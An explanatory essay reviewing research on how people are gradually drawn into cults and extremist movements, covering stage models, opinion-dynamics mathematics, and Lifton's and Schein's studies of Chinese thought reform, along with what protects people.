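# How people are persuaded step by step into cults and extremist movements, and what protects them

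## What recruitment and radicalization research tries to explain

Research on recruitment and radicalization examines how people come to join demanding religious and political groups, and how some come to support or commit violence for a cause. Sociologists, psychologists, criminologists and political scientists study groups ranging from communal religions such as the Hare Krishna movement to armed organisations such as al-Qaeda, and most think the change is usually gradual. In *Radicalisation Discourse*, a report for the UK Commission for Countering Extremism, Cottee reviewed the 50 most cited journal articles on radicalization and found broad agreement that it takes place over months or years. However, McCauley and Moskalenko (2017), in *Understanding Political Radicalization*, cite colleagues who find real case histories too irregular to call a process.

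*Cognitive and behavioral radicalization* (Wolfowicz, Litmanovitz and colleagues, 2021), a systematic review of 127 studies, identifies two questions as central to the field. The first is why some people radicalize when most others from the same groups, or living under the same conditions, do not. The second is why some people with radical views turn to violence when most never act on them.

Poverty, discrimination, anger at a war, and a lonely first year at university appear in the life stories of people who joined violent movements, but also in the lives of millions who joined nothing. An explanation of why one man joined must also account for why his brother, who grew up in the same house, did not. The same applies to religious groups. In *Religious Movements*, the sociologist Barker (1986) reports that nine in ten people who attended a Unification Church workshop in her own study did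 not join.

### Recruitment, conversion and radicalization

Recruitment is how a group gets an outsider to join. Conversion is a change in a person's beliefs and sense of who they are. Radicalization means coming to support, be willing to use, or actually use violence for a cause. A person can go through one of these without the others, though writers often treat them as the same. A convert may never join an organization. A young man may follow his brother into a militant group and pick up its doctrine afterwards, a sequence that McCauley and Moskalenko note in earlier research on jihadist networks. Most people who join an unusual religion never come to support or use violence.

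Radicalization researchers separate attitudes, intentions and behaviour. A woman who tells a pollster that bombing civilians is sometimes justified has a radical attitude. If she says she would take part in an attack herself, she has a radical intention, and planting the bomb is radical behaviour. To measure intentions, Moskalenko and McCauley (2009), in *Measuring Political Mobilization*, wrote two sets of questions, one about readiness for legal and non-violent political action and the other about readiness for illegal or violent action. Answers from American and Ukrainian students, and from an American internet panel, showed that the two kinds of readiness are distinct, though somewhat correlated, so keen activism is a poor measure of willingness to use violence.

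The same two psychologists picture opinion and action as separate pyramids. The opinion pyramid rises from people indifferent to the cause, through sympathizers and then those who justify violence, to those who feel a personal moral duty to take part in it. The action pyramid rises from people who do nothing, through legal activists and then lawbreakers, to terrorists who target civilians. People can skip levels in either pyramid. Some reach the top of the action pyramid with few radical opinions because they love a friend who is already inside, want revenge or status, or need to escape personal troubles. Scholars disagree about how much weight to give such cases. Cottee describes an ongoing dispute between a camp around John Horgan, which stresses friends and networks, and one around Peter Neumann, which thinks political action cannot be understood apart from political belief.

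Wolfowicz and colleagues, citing McCauley and Moskalenko, put the share of people with radical views who ever commit violence at under 1%. In a later article, *QAnon*, Moskalenko and McCauley (2021) project from polls that about 3% of US Muslims, or about 75,000 adults, agreed that jihad was a personal moral obligation. Fewer than 100 US Muslims had known links to terrorism between 2016 and 2018.

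The "under 1%" is only an order-of-magnitude estimate because its inputs are rough. The poll behind the 3% had 211 respondents, so that figure represents about six people. Three per cent of the 2.15 million adults in the calculation is nearer 65,000 than 75,000. Many believers understand jihad as an inner struggle, and the count of cases covers three years and only people the authorities found. Still, the gap is so wide that these errors hardly affect the conclusion. If a tenth as many people held the view, 100 cases among 6,500 would be about 1.5%.

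The article makes the same comparison for QAnon, the American conspiracy theory about a child-abusing elite. It counts about 36 million believers, 56 of whom had committed an ideologically motivated crime by late February 2021. This is weaker evidence, because a person can believe that a secret cabal runs the country without supporting violence.

### From brainwashing to radicalization

"Brainwashing" entered English in the 1950s as an explanation for why prisoners and students in communist China professed the beliefs of the people in charge of them after months of confession and group study. In the 1970s, parents and campaigners in North America and Europe applied the word to young adults who had joined the Unification Church, the Hare Krishna movement and similar groups. The explanation gained a much wider audience after November 1978, when more than 900 followers of the preacher Jim Jones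 died at Jonestown in Guyana, most of them by cyanide. Barker, reviewing the research eight years later, found that psychologists and psychiatrists mostly favoured the brainwashing explanation, while sociologists mostly opposed it, and noted that its supporters had rarely studied current members.

"Radicalization" came into general use after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and especially after four British citizens carried out the London bombings in July 2005. Governments wanted to know how people came to attack the country they had grown up in, and to stop future attackers earlier. Malthaner (2017), in *Radicalization*, points out that researchers studying the protest movements of the 1960s and 1970s had already used the word for whole groups that grew more violent as they clashed with the police and with rivals. In its newer use it mostly meant one person's gradual adoption of extremist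 ideas, with much less attention to the conflict around that person.

Scholars compare research on cult recruitment with research on radicalization because the two fields propose such similar mechanisms. Dawson (2009), in *The Study of New Religious Movements and the Process of Radicalization*, a paper for Canada's defence research agency, notes that researchers in both fields first assumed that recruits were making up for some deprivation, but kept finding unremarkable people, many of them educated and middle-class. Recruits to both kinds of group tend to have fewer social ties than other people and to join through friends and relatives, and the groups often depend on a charismatic leader. A few groups are studied in both fields, including Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese movement that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Yet for years the two sets of researchers had little contact.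 Dawson suspects this was because scholars of religion had just come out of a bitter dispute over brainwashing and did not want another.

New religious movements and terrorist groups also differ in ways that limit how far findings about one apply to the other. Joining a new religious movement is generally legal in democracies, and many movements recruit openly, so a sociologist can attend an introductory weekend and count who stays. Terrorist cells break the law and hide, so researchers usually learn about their members from court records and press reports after an arrest or an attack. Few religious movements turn violent. In those that did, Dawson is mainly concerned with how existing members changed together, while research interest in terrorist groups centers on how newcomers change. Length of contact varies too. A member of a communal movement may live with the group for years, whereas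 Wolfowicz and colleagues observe that radical attitudes can form slowly or almost at once.

Researchers in both fields have trouble naming what they study. Barker writes that after Jonestown, "cult" became a highly derogatory label that newspapers applied to very different movements. A survey in Washington, DC, in January 1979 included an invented group in a list of real ones. One respondent in ten claimed to have heard of it, and over a quarter disapproved of it. Many scholars now write "new religious movement" instead of "cult", but "extremist" has no such neutral substitute. Cottee found that none of 13 published definitions of radicalization was particularly clear about what extremism is. Who counts as radical also depends on what passes for moderate at the time. Moskalenko and McCauley give votes for women as an example of a once radical opinion.

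### Why recruits alone cannot explain recruitment

Researchers often study recruits by finding people who joined, or who carried out an attack, and looking for what their lives have in common. This method, called selection on the outcome, cannot show what made anyone join, because the same experiences may be just as common among people who did not.

Interviews with recruits alone cannot show whether loneliness makes people more likely to join a group. Suppose that a group approaches 1,000 people and 100 of them join, 80 of whom were lonely beforehand. If 720 of the 900 who refused were also lonely, then 80 of the 800 lonely people joined (10%), as did 20 of the 200 others (10%), so loneliness made no difference. With the same 100 recruits, if only 360 of the refusers were lonely, then 80 of the 440 lonely people joined (18%), compared with 20 of the 560 others (under 4%), and loneliness was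 a strong predictor.

The choice of comparison group also matters. If 80% of the people recruiters approach are lonely but only 30% of the town is, the recruiters are probably seeking out lonely people. This comparison explains whom they approach, but not who accepts.

In *The Base Rate Study* (2020), Clemmow, Schumann and colleagues took a list of traits and experiences that researchers had coded for 125 lone-actor terrorists and used it to survey 2,108 members of the public in Britain, the United States and Western Europe. The public reported many stressful experiences more often than coders recorded them for the terrorists, including a death in the family, money problems, difficult relationships, disrespect, and physical or verbal assault. Someone who had read only the terrorists' files could have taken any of these for a cause. The terrorists did more often have criminal convictions,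 a recent job loss, signs of thrill-seeking and contact with extremists. The two groups are hard to compare because the public answered for themselves, while coders worked from court papers and news reports, which must miss many private troubles. The study therefore cannot show that terrorists suffer less than other people, but it does show that many supposed warning signs are common among the public.

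Few studies of violent extremism include a control group. Clemmow and colleagues cite a review that found only six. Barker made the same complaint about research on religious movements in 1986, adding that people who read all the proposed explanations might wonder why every young adult had not joined. New evidence of any kind is scarce relative to the amount written. Of the 50 articles that Cottee examined, 13 rested mainly on new data and one drew on original interviews with terrorist offenders.

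### How to read a correlation

When a study includes people with and without the outcome, researchers often report the link between a factor and the outcome as a correlation, written r, which runs from -1 to 1. At either extreme the two follow a perfect straight line, rising together at 1 and moving in opposite directions at -1. At 0 they have no straight-line relationship. A correlation around 0.1 is small, around 0.3 is moderate, and 0.5 or more is large. Most of the factors that Wolfowicz and colleagues examined have correlations below 0.3.

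If a risk factor and radical attitudes both follow a bell curve and are unrelated, 50 of every 100 people in the upper half on the risk factor will also be in the upper half for radical attitudes. With a correlation (r) of 0.1, the number is 53. At 0.3 it is 60, and at 0.5 it is 67. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes along with variation in the other, which is 1%, 9% and 25% for these three correlations. Even with a large correlation, therefore, many guesses about individuals will be wrong.

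Predicting violence is even harder because so few people commit it. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 people with radical views will eventually commit violence, which is the top of the estimated range. A screening test that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the rest would flag 90 future offenders and 990 people who would never have hurt anyone.

A correlation also doesn't show which of two things came first. Most of the studies in the review are cross-sectional, meaning the researchers measured everything at one time. Moskalenko and McCauley's early student surveys were of this kind. According to *Is radicalization a family issue?*, a review of research on families, 140 American and 146 Ukrainian students rated how important their family was to them and how ready they were for illegal or violent political action. If students who cared less about their families were readier for violence,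 weak family ties may have contributed to the radicalism, the radicalism may have damaged family relationships, or a third factor, such as a quick temper, may have caused both.

A longitudinal study measures the same people repeatedly, so researchers can see whether the estrangement came before the radical views, but it does not rule out the quick temper as the explanation. Such a study also needs an enormous sample when the outcome is rare. If 3% of a population holds radical views and under 1% of those people commit violence, a study that follows 10,000 people will include about 300 with radical views and fewer than three who become violent. This is probably one reason why there is so much more research on radical attitudes than on radical behaviour. Wolfowicz and colleagues could assemble estimates for 101 factors in radical attitudes but only 33 in radical behaviour.

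No single study design avoids all of these problems, so researchers have drawn on theory, interviews, field counts of who joined and who left, case histories, laboratory experiments, surveys, online data, trials of protective measures and, more recently, tests of how language models respond to sustained persuasion.

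## Theories of how small steps lead to an extreme commitment

Theories of gradual commitment try to explain how people come to accept things they would have refused at the start. The best known began in the 1960s with work on religious conversion, and psychologists produced several more about terrorism after 2001. All of them divide the change into parts, but they differ on whether the parts come in a fixed order, whether belief comes before friendship and action, and whether violence needs a separate explanation.

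### Lofland and Stark's seven conditions

Lofland and Stark (1965), in *Becoming a World-Saver*, based their model on the first American followers of the Unification Church, whom Lofland had joined as an observer. They concluded that a person became a fully committed member only when seven conditions held together:

1. The person had felt acute tension for a long time, usually over a frustrated ambition.
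2. They tended to see problems in religious terms, rather than psychiatric or political ones.
3. They had found ordinary churches inadequate and thought of themselves as religious seekers.
4. They met the group at a turning point, such as a move, a business failure or the end of a degree.
5. They had, or formed, a close bond with at least one member.
6. They had no close ties outside the group, or none that held them back.
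7. They had daily contact with committed members.

Lofland and Stark compared the conditions to a funnel, because each one reduces the number of possible converts. People who met the first six became "verbal converts", who sincerely professed the doctrine but did little for the group. Daily contact turned most of them into "total converts", who gave the group their time and money. The change usually took weeks or months, and members tried to speed it up by persuading verbal converts to move in with them.

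Argument played a limited part in this. The doctrine built on beliefs every convert already held, in active spirits and a universe with a purpose. But converts grew attached to members while they still found the teaching doubtful or even bizarre. One graduate student had entrusted his life to the leader for weeks before she answered his intellectual objections. Lofland and Stark wrote that "final conversion was coming to accept the opinions of one's friends".

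Close ties to people outside the recruiting group, or social embedding, could stop the process. A newly married student who was close to converting announced in tears that he was leaving. He had chosen his wife, who was uncomfortable with the group. He still thought its message was probably true, and he took months to stop believing it.

Lofland and Stark thought that each of the seven conditions was necessary for joining this group, and that all seven together were sufficient. A single committed convert with no friend in the group would therefore prove them wrong, as would someone who met all seven conditions and didn't join. Tension is harder to test because they defined it by how people felt and found that the converts' problems were much like other people's, so a researcher could probably find similar problems in anyone's past. According to an encyclopedia entry by Breschel, Lofland later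 maintained that the model was only an example of how to build one for a particular movement.

### Moghaddam's staircase

The psychologist Fathali Moghaddam published his "staircase to terrorism" in 2005. As McCauley and Moskalenko summarize it, the staircase has six floors and narrows towards the top, and nobody can skip a floor. People on the ground floor feel that their group has less than it deserves. Some climb to the first floor, where they look for ways to improve their situation, and then to the second, where they grow angry at whoever they blame. On the third floor they accept a morality that justifies terrorism, and on the fourth they join a terrorist group. On the fifth they come to see enemy civilians as less than human, and so as legitimate targets.

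Argument matters most on the third floor of the staircase, where people accept a case for killing before they join anyone who kills. The model therefore implies that nobody joins a terrorist group before accepting its justification for violence. But McCauley and Moskalenko cite Marc Sageman, a researcher on jihadist networks, who found people who followed friends or relatives into a group and adopted its justification later. The staircase could still be the usual route, but defending that claim would require showing how many people take it.

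### The slippery slope and the two pyramids

McCauley and Moskalenko gave up the fixed order. Their two pyramids, one for opinion and one for action, classify how radical a person is, but Wolfowicz and colleagues point out that the pyramids do not explain how anyone moves up. McCauley and Moskalenko explain that movement with a separate list of mechanisms. *Mechanisms of Political Radicalization* (McCauley and Moskalenko, 2008) described twelve, including revenge for a personal injury, love for someone already in the group, and competition between rival groups. *Twelve Mechanisms of Radicalization to Terrorism* (Moskalenko and McCauley, 2026) still lists twelve, which now include a loss of social ties that opens a person to new ideas and new comrades.

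The mechanism most relevant to small steps is the "slippery slope". Recruits to armed groups usually carry out minor, non-violent tasks before anyone asks them to use a gun or a bomb. McCauley and Moskalenko argue that these tasks change recruits' beliefs through cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding inconsistent beliefs or acting against one's beliefs. Suppose a man who thinks of himself as decent delivers a package for a group of bombers. He can relieve his discomfort by deciding that the bombers have a point, which leaves him with less reason to refuse the next delivery.

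The size of the steps matters because people compare each act with the last one. McCauley and Moskalenko cite Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which volunteers believed they were giving someone electric shocks that rose by 15 volts at a time. Refusing to give 315 volts meant admitting that there was something wrong with giving 300.

On the slippery slope, people come up with arguments for what they have already done. In a group, they also hear arguments from one another. When people who lean the same way discuss an issue, their average opinion usually moves further in that direction. McCauley and Moskalenko give two reasons. The first is that members hear new arguments mostly for the side they already favour. The second is that they admire those who hold the group's view most strongly, so nobody wants to seem less committed than average. Because of the first, people can go wrong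 even if they sensibly weigh the arguments they hear.

If the slippery slope is the main route into violence, sudden leaps should be rare. McCauley and Moskalenko acknowledge some, including that of Wafa Idriss, the first female Palestinian suicide bomber, who seems to have acted within two weeks of deciding to. They believe such cases are uncommon but did not count them. The mechanism also implies that recruits' justifications grow after they act. Repeated interviews could count against this if they showed that recruits already held their most extreme views before their first task. Psychologists have tested parts of the idea in experiments on small requests.

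The full list of twelve mechanisms is harder to test than any one of them, because almost any terrorist's life will fit at least one. Radicalisation Research's *Mechanisms of political radicalization*, a review of the 2008 article, objects that the article offers many pathways without a theory of why people take one rather than another.

### Needs, narratives and networks

The psychologist Arie Kruglanski, Jasko and colleagues argue in *To the Fringe and Back* (2017) that most people are moderate because their needs restrain one another. A soldier may want glory, for example, but he also wants to stay alive. Extremism begins when one need outweighs the others. In violent extremism, they argue, this is the need for significance, the desire to matter and be respected by others.

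Kruglanski and Webber, in *The Psychology of Radicalization* (2014), identify three things that can arouse this need: humiliation, the threat of humiliation, and a chance to become someone important. The humiliation can be personal, such as a divorce that brings disgrace, or come from an insult to the person's religion or nation. They illustrate the threat with Japanese kamikaze pilots who wrote home that they did not want to die. Refusing the mission would have brought unbearable shame on them and their families.

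In this model, the need for significance does not by itself lead to violence, since people can also earn respect through work, sport or charity. A narrative links that need to violence by combining a grievance, someone to blame, and a way of fighting back that seems moral and effective. The network is the group of people who accept the narrative. Their agreement is much of what makes it persuasive, and they show respect to those who act on it.

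Under the three-N model, humiliated people should turn to violence mainly when the narratives around them present it as honourable. If those narratives favour peace, the same need for significance should lead to something other than violence. Kruglanski and Webber cite an experiment in which reminders of death made German students more supportive of groups like the Red Cross, provided the students had first seen words such as "peace" and "harmony". This evidence is indirect because the experiment treats a reminder of death as a loss of significance. *How Needs, Networks, and Narratives Promote a Willingness to Engage In Extremism* reports mixed results from four studies that looked more directly at how the model's three parts combine to make people willing to sacrifice for a cause.

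The model is so general that it is hard to disprove. Kruglanski and Webber treat revenge, honour, social status and loyalty to a leader as forms of the same quest, so almost any motive fits the model. McCauley and Moskalenko doubt that it differs from the older theory that people become aggressive when they have less status than they think they should. Kruglanski and colleagues also accept that some people do not need a network. Ted Kaczynski, who mailed bombs to people he associated with technology, and Anders Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011, worked out their own justifications. This seems right, but it leaves only two of the three Ns to explain lone attackers.

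### Where the models disagree

Only the staircase has a strict order. Readers often treat Lofland and Stark's conditions as a sequence too, and Greil and Rudy, in *What Have We Learned from Process Models*, describe them as "logically ordered stages". Lofland and Stark, however, wrote that the order in time could vary. For example, two people may be friends for years before one of them joins the group and the friendship starts to matter. Preventing one stage would prevent terrorism if everyone had to pass through it, but not if people could take another route.

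The models also differ on when belief develops. In the staircase model, people accept the case for violence, then join, then attack. In Lofland and Stark's model, friendship usually comes before belief, and belief before full commitment. In the slippery slope model, action can come before belief. Some of this disagreement may be about what counts as a belief. The converts Lofland and Stark studied believed in spirits before they met the group, but most began to expect the imminent end of the world only when they converted. Similarly, a man who follows his brother into a militant group may already share its grievances but not its case for killing civilians.

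To establish the order in which the factors arise, researchers would have to question the same people before and after they joined. In *An international tournament of risk factors for radical intentions*, Bélanger, Gómez and colleagues (2026) surveyed 10,407 people in 40 countries and related the results to the staircase and the three Ns. But they questioned each person only once, and they note that their design does not test any sequence among the factors.

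McCauley and Moskalenko argue most strongly that violence needs a separate explanation. They criticize the staircase model for treating the move from justifying terrorism to joining a terrorist group as just another step, even though few people with radical ideas act on them. Borum adds in *Radicalization into Violent Extremism I* that people can become involved in terrorism without radical beliefs. Wolfowicz and colleagues, however, think that radical beliefs probably underlie almost all terrorist acts.

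A belief can be a poor predictor of violence and still be common among violent people. Suppose 10,000 people in a population of a million hold radical views, and 90 of them commit violence, as do 10 of the other 990,000. Then 90% of the violent people are radicals, even though fewer than 1% of radicals are violent. Beliefs could therefore matter a great deal, but something else must explain why those 90 radicals acted and the other 9,910 did not.

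Whether people act on an extreme commitment may depend partly on practical circumstances. Kruglanski and colleagues include ability in their theory, since a would-be foreign fighter has to get past travel bans and reach the war. McCauley and Moskalenko describe Humam al-Balawi, who promoted jihad online for months but did nothing violent until Jordanian intelligence sent him to Pakistan. He later carried out a suicide attack on a CIA base in Afghanistan.

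### The objection that stage models are fitted backwards

Researchers often build stage models by starting with known terrorists and looking for steps they had in common. In 2007 two New York Police Department analysts, Mitchell Silber and Arvin Bhatt, derived four stages from eleven jihadist plots. Because they chose cases that had reached the last stage, they could not tell how many people had entered the first stage and stopped there.

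McKinnon, a sociologist who studies conversion stories, points out that converts reconstruct their life histories, which is also a problem for any theory that relies on those histories. Someone who now believes that life outside the group is empty may remember being unhappier than they were. Lofland and Stark could check some of what converts told them because they also interviewed relatives and workmates.

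Defenders of stage models reply that studying the pasts of known terrorists can at least disprove a stage. If the rule is that everyone must accept the case for terrorism before joining, one clear exception refutes it, regardless of how many people never joined. However, finding no exceptions would not show that the stage causes anything, just as the fact that all adult terrorists were once teenagers does not show that being a teenager causes terrorism.

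Another reply is that stage models can explain why terrorism is so rare. If one person in ten climbs from each floor of the staircase to the next, only one in 100,000 will get from the ground floor to the top. But the one-in-ten rate is an assumption, and testing this explanation would require counting the people on each floor.

Lofland and Stark describe some people who turned back, including the married student and a former soldier who moved back and forth between the group's headquarters and a psychiatric ward, unable to decide which explanation of his troubles to accept. But they had complete information on only 15 of 21 converts, and they give no comparable figures for people who did not convert.

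Comparisons with radicals who did not turn to violence are more informative. McCauley and Moskalenko describe a 2010 study by Bartlett, Birdwell and King, who compared 58 terrorists inspired by al-Qaeda with 28 non-violent Muslim radicals. Both groups distrusted the government, hated Western foreign policy and had felt excluded from society. But the non-violent radicals were more likely to have jobs, to have been to university and to have taken part in political protests. The samples were small. Some of the differences may also come from the sources, because the researchers interviewed most of the radicals but relied on court records and news reports for the terrorists.

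### The Friedkin–Johnsen model of opinion change

None of these theories indicates how far a person's opinion will move. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen developed a mathematical model in the 1990s that does, under simple assumptions. Each person repeatedly averages the opinions around them but keeps some weight on the opinion they started with. For a person *i* in a population of *n* people, the rule is:

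xᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − θᵢ) × [wᵢ₁x₁(t) + wᵢ₂x₂(t) + … + wᵢₙxₙ(t)] + θᵢxᵢ(0)

Here *t* is the number of rounds of discussion, and xᵢ(t) is person *i*'s opinion after those rounds, expressed as a number. Their starting opinion is xᵢ(0). The weight wᵢⱼ is how much *i* listens to person *j*, and wᵢᵢ is the weight *i* puts on their own current opinion. Each person's weights add up to 1. The weight on the starting opinion is θᵢ (theta), which ranges from 0, for someone with no attachment to that opinion, to 1, for someone who never changes their mind.

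*On final opinions of the Friedkin-Johnsen model over random graphs* (2024) shows that opinions settle if everyone either has a θ above 0 or is connected to someone who does. If θ is 0 for everybody, the rule becomes an older one named after the statistician Morris DeGroot, in which people who all influence one another generally end up agreeing. The main difference, according to *Opinion dynamics in social networks with stubborn agents* (2016), is that lasting disagreement in DeGroot's model is mostly due to a lack of communication, whereas in Friedkin and Johnsen's it can persist because people remain attached to their starting opinions.

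The numbers in this example are invented. A recruit and their outside friends start at 0, meaning no support for the cause, and the group's opinion is 100. The friends and the group never change their opinions, so θ is 1 for both.

| Recruit | Weight on group | Weight on friends | Weight on own current view | Final opinion if θ = 0 | Final opinion if θ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 50 | about 35 |
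| Isolated | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 100 | about 71 |

If the starting opinion has no weight, the isolated recruit's opinion moves from 0 to 60, then 84, then 93.6, and eventually approaches 100. The embedded recruit's opinion moves from 0 to 30, then 42, then 46.8. An opinion *x* has settled when another round leaves it unchanged, so for the embedded recruit *x* = (0.3 × 100) + (0.3 × 0) + 0.4*x*, which gives *x* = 50. If the weight on the starting opinion, θ, is 0.2, the embedded recruit's equation becomes *x* = 0.8 × (30 + 0.4*x*) + (0.2 × 0), and *x* is about 35. For the isolated recruit, 60 replaces 30 in that equation, and *x* is about 71.

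Social embedding helps in this example because the friends keep pulling the recruit back towards 0. It would help much less if the friends had no fixed opinion and listened only to the recruit and one another. If the recruit's starting opinion had no weight, the group would draw the recruit and the friends to 100. If it had a weight of 0.2, they would all settle at about 55. Lofland and Stark saw something similar among converts whose outside friends were also religious seekers and encouraged them to keep investigating.

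The weight on the starting opinion, θ, represents a prior commitment, which is a belief, role or rule that the person held before the persuasion began. Having such a commitment is different from being slow to change. With θ at 0, an embedded recruit who put 0.9 on their current view and split the rest equally between friends and group would still reach 50, only later. Someone who compares each new step only with yesterday's opinion can therefore be very cautious and still end up in the same place. The isolated recruit could also stop at 50, but would need a θ of 0.375.

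These results depend on weights that nobody measured, and real weights would change as a recruit grew closer to the group and saw less of old friends. The model treats a belief system as a single number and gives good and bad arguments the same effect. Because it only averages opinions, nobody can move beyond the most extreme opinion already present, although real groups sometimes invent more extreme ones. The model also doesn't predict whether a person at 71 will do anything violent.

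A prior commitment protects whatever opinion a person started with. Someone who grew up in the group would start at 100. If they left and gave outsiders the same weight, 0.6, that the isolated recruit gives the group, their opinion would fall to about 29 with a commitment of θ = 0.2, instead of to 0.

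## Interviews with people subjected to thought reform

In the Friedkin–Johnsen example, the recruit who listens to nobody outside the group moves furthest towards its opinion. Chinese prisons in the early 1950s put people in nearly the same position. They used thought reform, an official programme of confession, study and group pressure that aimed to turn prisoners, students and officials into supporters of the new Communist government. Unlike the converts whom Lofland and Stark studied, the prisoners could not leave, so their accounts show the effects of group pressure combined with force.

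### Whom Lifton and Schein interviewed

In *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism*, the American psychiatrist Lifton (1961) described 40 people he had interviewed in Hong Kong in 1954 and 1955. Twenty-five were Western civilians, about half of them missionaries, whom China had imprisoned and then expelled. Lifton usually met them within days of their release and spent 15 to 20 hours with each. The other 15 were Chinese intellectuals, most of whom had gone through thought reform at universities or special "revolutionary colleges". He saw some of them for more than a year, and needed an interpreter for 11 of the 15.

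All the Chinese interviewees had left for Hong Kong, and Lifton regarded them all as failures of thought reform. He could not interview the people who came to believe and stayed in China, on whom it might have worked best.

The psychologist Edgar Schein interviewed American soldiers in 1953 as they came home from prison camps in the Korean War, and later studied civilians too. For *Coercive Persuasion* (1961), Schein, Schneier and Barker drew on interviews with 15 Americans, some three to five years after their time in Chinese prisons. They chose people who had either changed their views or successfully resisted, so the 15 cannot show how common either result was.

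### One prisoner's course

Lifton's fullest example is a French doctor he calls Charles Vincent. Vincent had practised in China for 20 years when five armed men arrested him in Shanghai. They put him in a small cell with eight Chinese prisoners, who hoped to earn their own release by reforming him. He was never alone and had no allies. His cellmates sat in a circle around him and shouted that he was a spy. They also wrote down what he said and did and passed their notes to the prison authorities.

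Vincent's first interrogation lasted ten hours. The judge would not say what he had done, only that the government never arrested an innocent man. When Vincent continued to deny any crime, the judge ordered him handcuffed and then chained. Back in the cell he had to eat like a dog, using only his mouth, while his cellmates told him he could end this by confessing. He went eight days and nights without sleep. Lifton thinks this treatment broke down Vincent's sense of who he was and made him look for some guilt that would explain why he was being punished. Exhaustion may account for much of the effect, since Vincent said he could not remember what he had said two minutes earlier.

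By the end of the second day Vincent wanted only to get rid of the chains, so he invented an American spy ring. The judge rejected the story because Vincent could not supply consistent details. Vincent then began to report every conversation he could remember from his 20 years in China. After three weeks the officials told him to write about everyone he knew, and his descriptions gradually became denunciations. In Lifton's view, betraying friends bound prisoners to their captors, because each betrayal made it harder to turn back.

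About two months after the arrest, officials began teaching Vincent to see his past from "the people's standpoint". He had once told an American journalist that he had seen the Communist army's horse-drawn artillery, and officials now called this military intelligence. He had told another man the price of shoes and complained that he could not buy petrol, which they called economic intelligence. Vincent had said these things, so he only had to accept a new description of them.

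Vincent's wildest confession came first and later versions were closer to the facts, unlike a slippery slope, where each act is slightly worse than the last. Lifton argues that this order made the later versions easier to believe, because the prisoner felt he was moving towards the truth.

As Vincent began to comply, the officials suddenly became kind. They removed his chains, let him sleep for eight hours a night and promised to release him soon if he confessed completely and reformed. Three times he objected that he had not done something, and they put the chains back on for two or three days. The kindness gave him hope and a reason to help the officials with their work.

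Three weeks later Vincent joined the cell's study sessions, which took up ten to sixteen hours a day. One prisoner read aloud from a Communist text, and the others had to give their opinions and criticize one another's. Vincent also had to report his own "wrong thoughts", and if he stayed quiet for a week his cellmates accused him of resisting. Even daily life had a political meaning, so dropping a plate counted as wasting the people's money.

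After more than a year of this, the judge had him reduce his confession to eight "crimes". Vincent became skilled at pressing other prisoners to confess, and towards the end the prison let him teach medicine. He signed his confession in front of film cameras. The judge then sentenced him to three years, which he had already served, and China expelled him.

Vincent told Lifton he had come to believe much of what he said in prison, but called this "a special kind of belief", which he accepted partly to avoid trouble. Over dinner in Hong Kong, he admitted his crimes to a retired merchant he took for a Communist judge, and the next morning he wrote to his wife denying them all. He said he jumped to the other side when he did not feel safe.

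Lifton had only Vincent's word for most of this, and Vincent was frightened and confused when he gave it. But all 25 Westerners described the same general sequence, including some who had been held in prisons far apart, so the outline is probably reliable.

### How long the beliefs lasted

All 25 Westerners made incriminating confessions. When Lifton first met them, 15 were openly confused about what they believed, while the other ten seemed to have either converted or resisted. By 1958 he had news of 21, and he judged that only one, a Jesuit he calls Father Simon, was still truly a convert. Most had become more hostile to Communism than before their arrest.

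Even if the four people Lifton could not trace had all stayed converted, the total would be five converts out of 25. But everyone in the follow-up had left China, and most had gone back to people who opposed Communism. A Dutch priest, Father Vechten, said that after he stopped in Rome on the way home, his judgments became more like his old ones. Lifton's figures therefore show that the beliefs rarely lasted after people returned to the West, but not how long they would have lasted in China.

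Fear and guilt lasted longer. Vechten dreamed that he was back in a Chinese prison, and he felt ashamed that he had given in without being tortured. Many of the former prisoners also said the experience had made them stronger or more sensitive to other people.

Schein found a great deal of collaboration among the soldiers but little change of belief. Global Dashboard, a policy blog, describes how the Chinese would get a prisoner to admit that America had faults, then write and sign a list of them, and then present it to other prisoners or on the radio. It quotes Schein as saying that only a few men avoided collaborating altogether, and that most did things that seemed trivial to them but were useful to the Chinese. Schein and colleagues attribute the collaboration to the way the Chinese undermined the social structure of the prisoner group, and think the political teaching was not very effective.

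### How prisoners resisted

Almost every prisoner gave in to some demands, so resistance mostly meant complying while keeping one's own beliefs. Some of the prisoners Lifton interviewed worked out a theory of what their captors were doing, which made the next step less frightening. Others used humour, or avoided learning Chinese so they could take less part in the sessions.

Prisoners could draw on prior commitments to resist thought reform, and Lifton thought their most important method was to keep reminding themselves of who they had been. One priest said that whenever he had to give his views on the government, he began with "I am a priest. I believe in religion." A European professor secretly drew scenes from his past, including a boy in front of a Christmas tree, and smuggled the drawings out of prison.

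Resistance could also be less complete than it looked. One elderly bishop treated his imprisonment as a religious struggle against his own selfishness, and left prison condemning Communism as demonic. Yet ten months after his release he still accepted some Communist economics, telling Lifton that war was inevitable because America had lost many of its overseas markets.

These cases show how some people resisted, but not how well each method worked, because Lifton did not count how often the apparent converts had tried the same methods. He believed that personality type mattered less than how far guilt and shame could undermine a person's sense of identity, but he judged both the guilt and the outcome from the same interviews.

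### Milieu control and loaded language

Lifton concluded that eight features distinguish a thought reform environment, and he proposed them as a test for any group:

- **Milieu control:** the group controls what people hear, read and say, and whom they meet.
- **Mystical manipulation:** leaders arrange events that seem spontaneous and appear to serve a higher purpose.
- **The demand for purity:** people must rid themselves of everything the doctrine calls evil.
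- **The cult of confession:** nobody may keep private thoughts.
- **Sacred science:** the doctrine is both holy and scientifically certain.
- **Loading the language:** stock phrases settle questions before anyone thinks them through.
- **Doctrine over person:** people must reinterpret their own experience when it conflicts with the doctrine.
- **The dispensing of existence:** the group decides who has a right to exist.

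Lifton considered milieu control the most basic feature of thought reform. Chinese prisons used cellmates to watch a prisoner, whereas the state in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* uses a screen. The cellmates could also ask him what he was thinking when he was silent. The prisoner lost outside information and the privacy to compare it with what he was told. Lifton thought people need both to test whether something is true.

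Vincent's first weeks in Hong Kong fit this explanation. Another foreigner told him that meat was unavailable in northern China, and he began to question what he had learned in prison about Communist prosperity. A new French steamship in the harbour made him doubt that France had become an American colony. But he gained access to news at the same time as he escaped punishment for doubting, so it is impossible to tell from his case how much each contributed to the change.

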